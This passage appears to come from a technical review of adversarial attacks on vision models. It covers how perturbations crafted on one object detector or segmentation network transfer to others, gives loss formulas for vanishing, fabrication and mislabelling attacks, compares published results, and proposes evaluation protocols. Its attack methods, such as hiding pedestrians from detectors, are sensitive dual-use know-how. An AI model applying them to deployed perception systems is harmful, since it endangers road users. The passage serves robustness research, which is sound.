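$$I_i = I_{i-1}+\lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I_{i-1}}\cdot M$$

where $I_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ the summed loss, $\lambda$ the step size and $M$ a mask of the boxes that the surrogate currently predicts. Pixels outside the boxes stay the same, and a pixel where two boxes overlap changes twice as fast. Unlike PGD, the method keeps the size of each gradient entry as well as its sign. It stops when the surrogate finds no more objects or when the image reaches a chosen level of distortion or success.

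On COCO, perturbations from YOLOv8x lowered Faster R-CNN from 27.90 to 5.32 mAP, RetinaNet from 22.90 to 3.58, and a detector with a Swin-T backbone from 32.47 to 8.57. Pham and colleagues report these losses as success rates of 80.44%, 84.37% and 73.61%. The Faster R-CNN rate uses a clean score of 27.20, and the correct loss from 27.90 is 80.9%. They don't state which head the Swin detector has, so its result is better evidence about the backbone than about transformer detectors like DETR.

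The small YOLOv8n was a weaker surrogate. Its perturbations removed 51% of Faster R-CNN's score but only 26% of YOLOv8x's, so the larger YOLO model was not easier to attack despite being from the same family.

Results on PASCAL VOC are harder to trust. Every set of YOLOv8 perturbations left every detector at or below 1.25 mAP on VOC, yet those from YOLOv8n had left YOLOv8x at 29.52 on COCO. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN left YOLOv8x at 19.75 on VOC and 13.96 on COCO, a much smaller difference. There may have been a problem with the YOLOv8 images for VOC, or they may have been much more distorted.

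### Explaining the conflict over YOLO and Faster R-CNN

The success criterion could account for part of the gap between 30% and 81%. Pham and colleagues discard boxes with confidence below 0.5 before computing mAP. If an attack lowers every confidence score by 0.3, a COCO object that started at 0.7 falls to 0.4 and is discarded, which lowers mAP. A pedestrian who started at 0.95 is still detected, so the attack counts as a failure in a clothing test. In the physical tests by Huang and colleagues, people in ordinary clothes had average confidence scores of about 0.9, so an attack would have to lower them a lot to prevent detection.

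Besides visibility, the attacks differ in how many images a perturbation has to work on and which parts of the image it can change. A single texture has to work on every person, in every pose and from every camera angle. Pham and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each image and can change an object's outline and the background next to it. But faint, image-specific perturbations don't always transfer well. The targeted ones that Nguyen and colleagues computed on YOLOv3 lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only 10%.

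Budget may explain much of the difference between that 10% and the 81% from YOLOv8x. Pham and colleagues measure distortion as one minus the correlation between clean and perturbed pixel values. If the perturbation is unrelated to the image, the correlation is

$$\mathrm{NCC}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_\delta^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the clean pixel values and $\sigma_\delta$ that of the perturbation. In one example picture, the correlation was 0.9996 after the attack on YOLOv8n and 0.9436 after the attack on YOLOv8x. For an image with a standard deviation of 60, these values imply perturbations with typical sizes of about 1.7 and 21 on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation with a budget of 10/255 can't have a typical size above 10.

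Pham and colleagues suggest that larger models produce perturbations that generalise better. A simpler explanation, based on the example, is that larger models need more noise before they fail. The paper's transfer tables don't list distortion, so we can't tell how typical the example is. If YOLOv8n's perturbations were usually as small as 1.7, the amount of noise alone couldn't explain their 51% effect on Faster R-CNN. The untargeted loss and the longer runs (up to about 120 steps instead of 10) probably contributed too.

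None of these studies varies attack form, budget or criterion while holding the other two fixed. To separate their effects, an evaluator could apply both kinds of attack to the same rendered pedestrians and measure both the number of people missed and the drop in AP. A second run with the box perturbations limited to 10/255 would then show the effect of budget.

### Newer YOLO models and open-vocabulary detectors

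Huang and colleagues also tested their YOLOv2 texture on the smallest versions of three recent YOLO models. YOLOv8 detected 63.8% of the pedestrians, YOLOv10 detected 67.1% and YOLOv12 detected 92.4%. On YOLOv12, the new texture worked about as well as an older one, AdvReal, with which 92.6% of pedestrians were detected. The paper gives no results for plain clothing on these three models, so the attack may not have caused all of the misses.

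Open-vocabulary detectors such as GLIP and Grounding DINO accept a text description of the objects to find. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked them with perturbations computed jointly on four conventional detectors, GLIP models lost 6% to 14% of their mAP and Grounding DINO models lost 6% to 9%. DETR, a transformer detector, lost 25%, slightly more than the 23% lost by a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. RTMDet, a recent convolutional one-stage detector, lost 10% to 12%, so a transformer was neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance in this test.

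Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer detectors may benefit from their architecture, training methods or larger training sets, but their comparison varies all three at once. Grounding DINO lost only 5% to 8% even when GLIP was one of the two surrogates, so a lack of similar surrogates does not fully explain its resistance. GLIP itself lost only 10% to 13% under the same attack, which may have been poorly suited to this type of model.

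A weak attack can make other detectors look robust as well. The targeted attack by Nguyen and colleagues removed only 8% of DETR's mAP, even with direct access to the model. The attention attack cut the mAP of a DETR of the same type from 42.1 to 0.97 points, with a smaller perturbation budget and the same number of steps.

### Testing the proposed causes

Researchers have attributed differences in transfer to several parts of the detector. A fair test of any one part would change only that part and keep the backbone, training and attack the same. Existing comparisons come close to this for some parts, but none fully isolates a cause.

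Pham and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, which has a proposal stage, and RetinaNet, which doesn't, both with ResNet-50 backbones. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN removed 97% of RetinaNet's score, and those from RetinaNet removed 92% of Faster R-CNN's. A proposal stage evidently gives little protection against faint perturbations from a detector with a similar backbone. It may be different for patches. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which two-stage detectors resisted patches better, and they attribute this partly to features that each draw on a smaller area of the image. This explanation would fit the low success of YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN, but Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

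**Anchors.** FCOS resembles RetinaNet but has no anchors. With ResNet-50 backbones, single-surrogate attacks by Nguyen and colleagues removed an average of 6.6% of FCOS's score and 11.1% of RetinaNet's. The absence of anchors is unlikely to explain FCOS's advantage, because the gap nearly vanished with ResNet-101 backbones, when perturbations computed jointly on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 removed 14.7% from FCOS and 15.5% from RetinaNet.

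**Non-maximum suppression (NMS).** Huang and colleagues' texture lowered recall, the share of pedestrians found, by 19.1 points more than AdvReal did on YOLOv8 and by 18.8 points more on YOLOv10, which works without NMS. These results don't support their claim that the texture's advantage over older ones grows on YOLOv10. The two models also had similar recall, which gives no sign that NMS matters much, although they differ in other ways.

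**Global attention.** The strong transfer between DETR and DINO shows that a detector doesn't need global attention to be vulnerable. *Corrupting Attention* attributes the weakness to attention itself, because four different corruptions of the attention scores all reduced DETR to below 3 mAP. But the perturbation has to pass through the backbone to reach the attention layers, and it distorts the backbone's features on the way. An equally strong attack on those features alone would show whether corrupting attention adds to the damage.

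The direction of transfer gives no clear support for attention as a cause either. With clothing textures, Deformable DETR was a stronger surrogate than YOLO. With the faint targeted attack, perturbations made on YOLOv3 lowered DETR's score by 8.0%, while those made on DETR lowered YOLOv3's by 4.9%. In a related test, random noise lowered DETR's score by 5.5% and YOLOv3's by 2.8%. Subtracting the effect of noise leaves about two points in both directions, so the asymmetry may reflect only the detectors' different sensitivity to noise.

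Perturbations transfer between DINO and the original DETR, even though DINO uses feature maps at several resolutions and DETR uses only one. Nazeri and colleagues also found high transfer between DETR models with coarser and finer feature maps, but each of those models uses a single map, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of using several. Training one detector with and without a feature pyramid, on the same backbone, would directly test whether multi-scale features affect transfer.

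### Classifier-crafted perturbations on transformer detectors

The GAMA tests used only generators trained against multi-label classifiers, so they don't show that transformer detectors are generally easier to attack with perturbations from a classifier than Faster R-CNN is. It is unknown whether PGD or DIM on an ordinary ImageNet classifier would give the same ranking.

The attacked images may also have been shrunk, which complicates the comparison. Carion and colleagues report that DETR is weaker than Faster R-CNN on small objects, so shrinking could have increased DETR's drop in score. Shrinking is less likely to explain why Deformable DETR lost 60% of its score to the same BIA generator, because Deformable DETR detects small objects better than DETR does.

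Transformer classifiers might also be better surrogates for these detectors. *Corrupting Attention* lists a transferred attack, GALD, that was designed for vision transformers and lowered DETR from 42.1 to 20.6 mAP at 16/255. The list doesn't name the surrogate, so the attack may not have been crafted on a classifier.

To resolve these questions, an evaluator could perturb full-size COCO images by running the same untargeted attack on two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with noise as a control. The detectors tested should include Faster R-CNN, DETR and DINO with ResNet-50 backbones, and a second DINO with a Swin backbone. Comparing the two DINO models would show how much of any resistance comes from the backbone.

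## Telling apart vanished, invented and mislabelled objects

Most transfer results so far are drops in mAP, which don't show whether the detector missed an object (vanishing), reported one that is absent (fabrication) or gave an object it found the wrong class (mislabelling). Researchers have measured how well untargeted attacks transfer between detectors, but the published evidence on whether vanishing and fabrication attacks transfer is little more than one example picture. One study of perturbations crafted on classifiers counts the errors separately and finds that most errors are vanished objects when the perturbation is strong.

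### Three errors with the same mAP

In this example, the street photograph with two cars and a pedestrian is the whole test set. The detector finds all three objects in the clean image. The table shows its output under each of three attacks, with the confidence of every box.

| Effect of the attack | Boxes in the output | Car AP | Pedestrian AP | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | car 0.95, car 0.80, pedestrian 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
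| Second car vanishes | car 0.95, pedestrian 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| False pedestrian appears | car 0.95, car 0.80, false pedestrian 0.97, pedestrian 0.90 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second car becomes a "truck" | car 0.95, truck 0.80, pedestrian 0.90 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The photograph contains no trucks, so the average excludes the "truck" class. Each attack lowers the average by 0.25, but a vehicle might hit the car that the detector missed, brake for the pedestrian that isn't there, and steer around the car labelled "truck" as it would if the label were correct.

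Errors of the same kind can also affect mAP differently. If the false pedestrian had a confidence of 0.60, below that of the real one, mAP would stay at 1, although a system that acts on every box with confidence above 0.5 would still react to it. If the pedestrian vanished instead of the second car, mAP would drop to 0.5, because the photograph has no other pedestrian.

### The loss behind each attack

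Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built attacks for each of these errors. TOG stands for Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient. The attacks use PGD on the detector's own training loss but change the answer against which the loss is computed. For YOLOv3, the loss has terms for objectness, class and box position. If the chosen answer is an empty image, the objectness term becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{obj}(x',\emptyset)=-\sum_{i}\log(1-\hat C_i)$$

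where $\hat C_i$ is the detector's probability that candidate box $i$ contains an object. A box with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the sum, and a box with 0.1 adds only 0.11. Lowering the sum therefore removes detections, and raising it creates them. The table gives the version in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, a later paper by the same group.

| Aim | Answer used in the loss | Terms | Direction |
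|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | empty image | objectness | down |
| Fabrication | empty image | objectness | up |
| Mislabelling | same boxes, chosen wrong labels | all, but only the labels change | down |
| Untargeted | correct boxes and labels | all | up |

The original paper also used all the loss terms in its vanishing and fabrication attacks. Its fabrication attack raises the full loss against the detector's output on the clean image, which is nearly the same as the later paper's untargeted attack. This overlap makes sense for YOLOv3, because most of its candidate boxes are empty and raising their loss raises their objectness scores. On four example images, the untargeted attack made a Faster R-CNN report false objects in three and no objects in the fourth.

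Using objectness alone made the fabrication attack stronger. With direct access to SSD300, the original attack reduced mAP to 7.34 and the later one reduced it to 0.57. For YOLOv3 on COCO, the scores were 5.89 and 1.46. The vanishing attack's scores changed much less, from 5.58 to 5.54 on SSD300 and from 0.51 to 0.41 on YOLOv3. The clean scores differ slightly between the two papers.

The later paper defines a separate success rate for each aim:

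- **Vanishing** is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers any longer.
- **Fabrication** is the share of images in which the number of boxes has gone up.
- **Mislabelling** is the share of originally detected objects whose box remains but now has the chosen label.

The fabrication rate misses some successful attacks. If an attack hides all three objects in the street photograph and invents three others, the number of boxes stays the same and the attack counts as a failure. The fabrication rate is also a share of images, while the other two rates are shares of objects, so an evaluator can't use them to rank the three aims.

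### How the aims differ between detectors

YOLOv3 multiplies objectness by class probability, so an attacker can hide a car by lowering its objectness without changing its predicted class. SSD and RetinaNet have no separate objectness score and instead treat "background" as another class. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (Li and Shafto, 2024) therefore uses the class loss for both vanishing and mislabelling attacks on these two detectors.

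Faster R-CNN can reject an object at either of its two stages, the region proposal network or the detection head. Lowering an object's objectness score may achieve little if its proposal still reaches the head, so Li and Shafto attacked both the objectness loss and the head's class loss to make objects vanish. To make the detector mislabel objects, they attacked only the head's class loss.

DETR gives each of its 100 object queries a probability for every class and for "no object". Hiding a car means moving probability from "car" to "no object", whereas mislabelling it means moving probability to another class. Nguyen and colleagues note that attacks on detectors without an objectness score use class confidence instead. To fabricate objects, an attacker would have to turn queries that normally produce "no object" into detections, which allows at most 97 false boxes in the street photograph.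 Some could be duplicates of a real car, because DETR has no non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove them.

### Why a chosen label should be harder to transfer

A perturbation usually affects the victim less than the surrogate, and a mislabelling attack can easily fail as a result. Suppose both detectors report only boxes with a confidence above 0.5, and both score a car 0.90 for "car" and 0.05 for "truck". On the surrogate, a mislabelling attack moves 0.70 from "car" to "truck", which leaves 0.20 and 0.75. If the victim's scores shift only 60% as much, they become 0.48 and 0.47. Neither reaches the threshold, so the car vanishes instead of being labelled a truck. A vanishing attack that lowered the "car" scores by the same amounts would have succeeded on both detectors.

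Fabrication could still transfer more easily than vanishing. An attacker who wants to hide a car has to suppress every box that covers it, but one who wants to add a false object needs only one of thousands of empty boxes to cross the threshold. An untargeted attack also isn't always the easiest way to disrupt a particular object. Li and Shafto expected targeted attacks to work better, because an untargeted attack spreads its gradient over all the objects in the image.

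White-box results support part of the argument. The TOG attack, when set to give each object its least likely label, gave nearly all objects a wrong label but fewer than 80% the intended one. When Li and Shafto perturbed one object to disrupt another elsewhere in the image, vanishing attacks succeeded more often than mislabelling attacks on all five detectors they tested.

### What the transfer results show

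*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* measures transfer only for untargeted attacks. Its tests used VOC images, ten steps and a budget of about 8/255. Over the 20 pairs of different detectors, TOG perturbations removed an average of 19% of the victim's mAP. The smallest loss was 0.4%, when perturbations made on Faster R-CNN were tested on SSD300, and the largest was 51%, when perturbations made on SSD300 were tested on SSD512.

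The targeted attack in Nguyen and colleagues' transfer tests lowered mAP by an average of 7% over 42 pairs, using the same number of steps and a slightly larger perturbation budget. The difference is consistent with the argument, but the detectors and images also differed, and the targeted attack was not designed to lower mAP. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) counts how often detectors output the attacker's chosen labels, and reports much lower success on unseen detectors than on the surrogates.

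For the other aims, both TOG papers rely on one picture of a person on a bicycle, with SSD300 as the surrogate:

- **SSD512**, which shares the surrogate's design and backbone, detected nothing under the vanishing attack and many false objects under the fabrication attack. Mislabelling with the most likely wrong label had no effect, and mislabelling with the least likely label produced false objects instead.
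- **YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone** reported false objects under the fabrication attack, but the vanishing attack caused a different kind of error.
- **YOLOv3 with a DarkNet-53 backbone** resisted both the vanishing and the fabrication attack. The papers contradict themselves on whether the least-likely-label attack affected it.

Neither mislabelling attack kept its intended effect on SSD512, as expected from the argument. Fabrication kept its effect on two victim models and vanishing on one, but one picture is not enough to show which transfers better.

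Nguyen and colleagues re-ran three TOG attacks with different aims, but only with direct access to the attacked detector. After ten steps, the untargeted attack had removed 60% of YOLOv3's mAP, the vanishing attack 39% and the fabrication attack 27%. After one step, the vanishing attack had removed the most, 24%, compared with 15% and 14% for the other two. Their version seems much weaker than the original, in which the vanishing attack removed 99% of a YOLOv3 model's mAP on COCO with a smaller budget. They rewrote the code for another software framework and warn that results may differ.

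The attack by Pham and colleagues can continue until the surrogate detects nothing, so it comes closest to a large test of whether vanishing transfers. But the transfer results don't separate missed objects from other errors.

### Errors caused by classifier-crafted perturbations

The loss used to attack a classifier doesn't involve boxes, so it doesn't target any one of the three errors. Raising this loss weakens the evidence for the correct label, which would tend to make a detector miss the object. It may also strengthen the evidence for another label, which would tend to make the detector mislabel the object. Dispersion reduction doesn't promote any particular label and would probably mainly hide objects, but Lu and colleagues report only overall scores, not separate counts for each error.

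*Demiguise Attack* (2021) provides the most direct evidence. It computed perturbations on four ImageNet classifiers and tested them on YOLOv3 and a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack has two versions, one based on Carlini–Wagner and one on MI-FGSM, and both measure the size of a perturbation by estimating how visible it is to people. The table gives the number of images with each error for two of the four classifiers.

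| Surrogate | Attack | Victim | Vanished | Mislabelled | Extra object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Carlini–Wagner | YOLOv3 | 197 | 86 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | Carlini–Wagner | Faster R-CNN | 337 | 215 | 187 |
| ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | YOLOv3 | 777 | 201 | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | Faster R-CNN | 776 | 111 | 9 |
| VGG-19 | Carlini–Wagner | YOLOv3 | 413 | 557 | 140 |
| VGG-19 | Carlini–Wagner | Faster R-CNN | 579 | 395 | 107 |
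| VGG-19 | MI-FGSM | YOLOv3 | 723 | 282 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | MI-FGSM | Faster R-CNN | 746 | 182 | 13 |

With MI-FGSM, vanished objects were by far the most common error for every surrogate and both detectors, and extra objects appeared in at most 2.1% of images. Carlini–Wagner caused more varied errors. When its perturbations were generated on VGG-19, YOLOv3 mislabelled objects in more images than it missed them.

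The study doesn't count errors on the clean photographs, which is a serious gap because COCO detectors aren't trained to recognise most ImageNet classes. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, the counts for VGG-19, Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2 differ by at most 14 images in any category. This close agreement suggests a common cause, possibly errors that the detectors would also make on the clean photographs. The much lower counts for ResNet-50 are evidence against a high clean error rate, unless the researchers scored those images differently.

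Comparing the two attacks avoids some of this problem, since any clean errors should be similar for both. For all four surrogates, more objects vanished and fewer extra objects appeared with MI-FGSM than with Carlini–Wagner. This may be because the MI-FGSM perturbations were larger. Their budget is given as 0.4 without a scale, which would be about 23/255 if it applies to normalised pixel values and 102/255 if it doesn't.

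A whole-image perturbation may also hide an object by changing its surroundings. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, searched for the smallest sets of pixels that were enough to produce a detection, and 62% of these sets lay at least partly outside the bounding box. Simple changes to the pixels inside the box removed a YOLO model's detection in 7.8% of cases, and changes to those outside removed it in 3.3%. They queried the model under attack and didn't test transfer, but they recorded removed, relabelled and added detections separately.

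### Dividing an mAP loss by error type

No published study appears to divide the mAP lost to a transferred attack into missed, false and mislabelled detections. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) comes closest, using background patches meant to be imperceptible. It tests the loss terms that disrupt correct detections separately from the term that adds false ones, and finds that false detections alone greatly reduce performance. All the terms together lowered mAP at an IoU of 0.5 by about 42%. The experiment separates the attacker's aims, but a perturbation with one aim can still cause several kinds of error.

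Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, provide a tool that an evaluator could use for the errors themselves. It sorts a detector's mistakes into six types and then corrects one type at a time to see how much the score rises:

| Error | Definition | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Class | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | change the label |
| Position | right class, but IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | move the box |
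| Class and position | wrong class, and IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | delete the box |
| Duplicate | a better-scoring box has already matched the object | delete the box |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | delete the box |
| Missed | no box, and no class or position error, accounts for the object | remove the object from the count |

The weight of an error type $o$ is $\Delta AP_o = AP_o - AP$, where $AP_o$ is the score after correcting errors of that type. In the street photograph, the vanished car gives a missed error, the false pedestrian a background error and the "truck" a class error, each with a weight of 0.25. The tool therefore separates three attacks that are indistinguishable by mAP alone.

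Each correction must start from the original predictions. Bolya and colleagues found that if the corrections accumulate, the error types corrected last look much more important than they are. Because the errors interact, the separate weights may not add up to the total loss, so an evaluator shouldn't present them as shares of it.

For a transfer test, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Run the victim on the clean images, the attacked images and a noise control, all at the same size.
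2. Compute the six weights for each run and compare the attacked run with the other two.
3. Follow every object that the victim found in the clean image, and record whether the attacked output still contains it, gives it another label, misplaces its box or misses it.
4. Count the new boxes that overlap no object, using the confidence threshold that the real system would use.
5. Give the results for pedestrians and other important classes separately.

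The counts in steps 3 and 4 are needed because the weights can be misleading when an attack is very strong. If every object vanishes, removing the missed ones leaves nothing to score. The counts also include false boxes whose confidence is too low to affect mAP but high enough for the system to act on.

For missed objects, an evaluator could also look for the part of the detector that failed, as *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) does for ordinary errors. Faster R-CNN might generate no proposal for an attacked pedestrian, or its head might reject a good proposal as background. Comparing these failures for perturbations crafted on classifiers and on detectors would show whether the two kinds of attack hide objects in the same way.

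## Testing transfer between segmentation networks

Results on transfer between segmentation networks range from almost no effect to an almost total loss of mIoU. Early studies concluded that adversarial perturbations hardly transfer between these networks, while a 2021 study concluded that they can transfer easily. Most of the disagreement comes from three choices in test design: whether the attack is aimed at a particular wrong output, whether the two networks have the same backbone, and whether the perturbation is designed to work at more than one image size.

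### Early evidence of poor transfer

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether a perturbation remains effective when the image scale changes. They used DeepLab v2, which processes each image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same weights and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. They computed perturbations, limited to 8/255, at one size and at all three together. They used the one-step, untargeted FGSM and a ten-step attack that targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability at each pixel.

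The table gives the percentage of the clean IoU that each victim kept. The surrogate was DeepLab v2 with a ResNet-101 backbone.

| Victim | One untargeted step, full size | One untargeted step, all sizes | Ten targeted steps, full size | Ten targeted steps, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate at half size | 84.8 | 60.3 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| Surrogate at three-quarter size | 62.2 | 50.8 | 89.9 | 20.4 |
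| Surrogate at full size | 37.7 | 37.2 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| DeepLab v2, VGG | 66.9 | 66.5 | 86.3 | 80.9 |
| FCN, VGG | 65.8 | 65.4 | 84.9 | 78.5 |
| FCN, ResNet | 63.5 | 63.1 | 80.3 | 74.1 |

The targeted perturbation nearly destroyed the output at full size but did almost nothing at half size, although the weights were identical. Computing the perturbation at all three sizes solved that problem, but it still had little effect on the other networks, so scale was not the only obstacle. The one-step attack was weaker on the surrogate but transferred better. The two attacks differ in both aim and number of steps, so the table can't show which difference mattered.

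In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) trained three copies of DRN-D-22, a dilated residual network, that differed only in initialisation. They then tried to make each copy output a picture of Hello Kitty as its label map. On the copy used to craft the attack, at least 96% of the pixels took the chosen label, but the attack rarely transferred to the other two. They ran similar tests with two other architectures and with driving images from BDD100k, and concluded that such perturbations barely transfer.

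Their strict measure of success compares the victim's output with the target segmentation, leaving out pixels whose true label already matches the target. If a victim labelled the whole street at random, the attack would count as a failure. One of their two attacks, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), stops as soon as it fools the surrogate.

As a control, Xiao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on classifiers with the same architectures and found high transfer. They concluded that the low transfer comes from segmentation itself, not the architectures. But the classifiers worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, and forcing a single wrong label is much easier than forcing a whole label map.

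Xiao and colleagues suggest that perturbations may transfer poorly because they concentrate on one region, and each network uses the context around that region differently. A related test gives this some support. When a network segments two overlapping crops of a clean image, the labels in the overlap mostly agree, but on attacked images they disagree. The perturbation's effect therefore depends on the part of the image around each pixel. Xiao and colleagues used this disagreement to detect attacks and left the reason for the poor transfer to later work.

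### Overfitting to the surrogate

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, used untargeted attacks and counted any loss of mIoU as success. The perturbation budget was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 7.65/255, and each step was a third of that. They computed perturbations on three surrogates: FCN8s with a VGG-16 backbone, and PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with ResNet-50 backbones. They tested the perturbations on these networks, a coarser FCN, and versions of PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with ResNet-101 backbones. All the networks were trained and tested on VOC and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

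The first experiment tested whether perturbations overfit to the surrogate as the number of steps grew. With classifiers, transfer improved over the first steps but was poor again after 100 or more, especially when the surrogate was a ResNet. The difference between surrogates was larger with segmentation networks. Perturbations from PSPNet with ResNet-50 began to overfit after about five steps, while those from FCN8s with VGG-16 showed no overfitting even after 10,000.

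Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shortcut connections in ResNet, which carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output. They think a long attack adapts to what these blocks have learned, which differs from what other networks have learned. They assume the attack overfits so quickly because the loss averages over every pixel, which gives a very accurate gradient for the surrogate. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The VGG surrogate also had a simpler head than the ResNet surrogates, so the head could be part of the cause. Testing a PSPNet with a VGG backbone would separate the effect of the head from that of the backbone.

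The number of steps therefore needs tuning for each surrogate. The tests by Lu and colleagues don't apply to this choice, because they covered transfer from classifiers to detectors, where longer attacks kept doing more damage. An evaluator without access to the victim can test the perturbation on another public segmentation network as the attack runs and stop when that network's mIoU begins to rise, which is a sign of overfitting to the surrogate.

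### Dynamic scaling

Even the VGG perturbations, which didn't overfit, transferred only partly, which Gu and colleagues attribute to scale. A PSPNet perturbation left that network with an mIoU of 2.17 at full size, 56.11 at three-quarter size and 64.0 at half size. For FCN8s, the scores were 0.97, 10.67 and 50.74. The perturbations clearly lost most of their effect, though the exact share is unknown because the table omits the clean scores at the smaller sizes.

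Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation adds 8 to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next, the changes cancel when the image is shrunk to half its width. A coarser pattern survives, but at half its original width, so it activates different filters. Even without resizing, two networks can respond to patterns of different sizes, because one may recognise a car from small details and the other from a wide area.

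Dynamic scaling makes the perturbation work at many sizes. Each step of the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw a ratio at random between 0.5 and 1.5.
2. Resize the perturbed image and its label mask by that ratio. The 1000 by 600 street photograph might become 700 by 420.
3. Take an ordinary PGD step, tracing the gradient back through the resizing to the original pixels.

In symbols, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW}\mathrm{CE}\left(f(\psi(x'))_i,\ \psi(Y)_i\right)$$

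where $x'$ is the perturbed image, $Y$ the label mask, $\psi$ the random resizing, $H$ and $W$ the height and width, and CE the cross-entropy at pixel $i$. The diverse inputs method (DIM) also resizes at random, but it was designed for classifiers, whose label stays the same when the image changes size. A segmentation mask has to change with the image, or the loss would compare pixels with the wrong labels.

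The table gives mIoU on VOC for some of the pairs. R50 and R101 stand for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

| Surrogate | Victim | Clean | Fixed scale | Dynamic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, R50 | FCN8s, VGG-16 | 69.10 | 44.17 | 19.95 |
| PSPNet, R50 | PSPNet, R101 | 79.11 | 37.06 | 16.10 |
| PSPNet, R50 | DeepLabv3, R50 | 78.17 | 6.57 | 2.56 |
| FCN8s, VGG-16 | PSPNet, R50 | 78.55 | 29.79 | 12.21 |
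| FCN8s, VGG-16 | PSPNet, R101 | 79.11 | 40.32 | 20.38 |
| DeepLabv3, R50 | FCN8s, VGG-16 | 69.10 | 26.19 | 19.63 |
| DeepLabv3, R50 | PSPNet, R101 | 79.11 | 22.01 | 12.32 |

The FCN8s rows isolate the effect of scaling, because both attacks ran for 1,000 steps. For the ResNet surrogates, the fixed-scale attack ran for five steps, the number at which it performed best, and dynamic scaling again ran for 1,000. The extra steps are part of the method here, since random resizing keeps the attack from overfitting. Gu and colleagues found no overfitting with dynamic scaling even after 10,000 steps, and transfer was already good after 200.

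Results on Cityscapes were similar. FCN8s perturbations lowered the mIoU of PSPNet with ResNet-50 from 64.9 to 17.95 at a fixed scale and to 3.72 with dynamic scaling. PSPNet perturbations lowered that of FCN8s from 59.3 to 24.10 and 10.49, respectively. Varying the size by up to 10% gave much of the improvement, and going beyond 50% brought no more. Dynamic scaling also made resizing the attacked image a weaker defense. At half size, the PSPNet perturbation made with dynamic scaling left an mIoU of 21.85 instead of 64.0.

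### Why the studies disagree

The two papers report similar results where their tests are similar. In Arnab and colleagues' tests, a one-step untargeted perturbation from a ResNet surrogate reduced a VGG-based FCN to 65.8% of its clean score. The fixed-scale attack on PSPNet reduced a similar FCN from 69.10 to 44.17 points, or 64% of its clean score, at nearly the same perturbation budget. The papers draw opposite conclusions mainly because dynamic scaling then lowered that 64% to 29%.

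The attack's aim explains much of the remaining difference in transfer. As with detectors, transferring a chosen label is harder than transferring an arbitrary error, and the perturbations of Xiao and colleagues had to transfer chosen labels across a whole image. Gu and colleagues didn't test targeted attacks, so it remains unknown whether dynamic scaling would make them transfer between networks.

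The backbone also affected transfer, and more than the head did, as in the detector tests. At a fixed scale, PSPNet perturbations reduced a DeepLabv3 with the same ResNet-50 backbone to 6.57 points, but a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 kept 37.06. Segmentation networks with a ResNet-50 often start from the same ImageNet weights, whereas the three copies of DRN-D-22 had the same architecture but different starting weights. This might explain why sharing a backbone helped transfer here but sharing an architecture didn't help between the DRN-D-22 copies, although the attacks also had different aims.

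The VGG surrogate did almost as much damage to the ResNet-101 PSPNet as the ResNet-50 surrogate did, even though VGG is less closely related to the target's backbone. The target scored 40.32 points under the VGG attack and 37.06 under the ResNet-50 attack. The gap was about the same with dynamic scaling.

The weakest early results are also consistent with the small size of DAG's perturbations. The perturbations Xie and colleagues computed on a VGG network lowered the score of a ResNet-101 DeepLab by about 3%, while fixed-scale perturbations computed on FCN8s with VGG-16 lowered the score of a DeepLabv3, also with a ResNet backbone, by 49%.

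### Weighting the pixels

TranSegPGD takes a different approach and changes how much each pixel counts in the loss. Jia, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *TranSegPGD*, start from an earlier attack, SegPGD, which gives more weight to pixels that the surrogate still labels correctly. Without this weighting, pixels that are already wrong can dominate the gradient. A second stage then favours the pixels whose predictions have moved furthest from their clean values, on the theory that a large shift is more likely to carry over to another network. The attack measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

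$$D_i=\sum_j p'_{ij}\log\frac{p'_{ij}}{p_{ij}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ at pixel $i$ in the clean image and $p'_{ij}$ the probability after perturbation. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.9 for "car" and 0.1 for "road". If the attack moves it to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.75. If it moves to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. Both pixels are now wrong, but if the average over the image is 1, only the second gets the higher weight.

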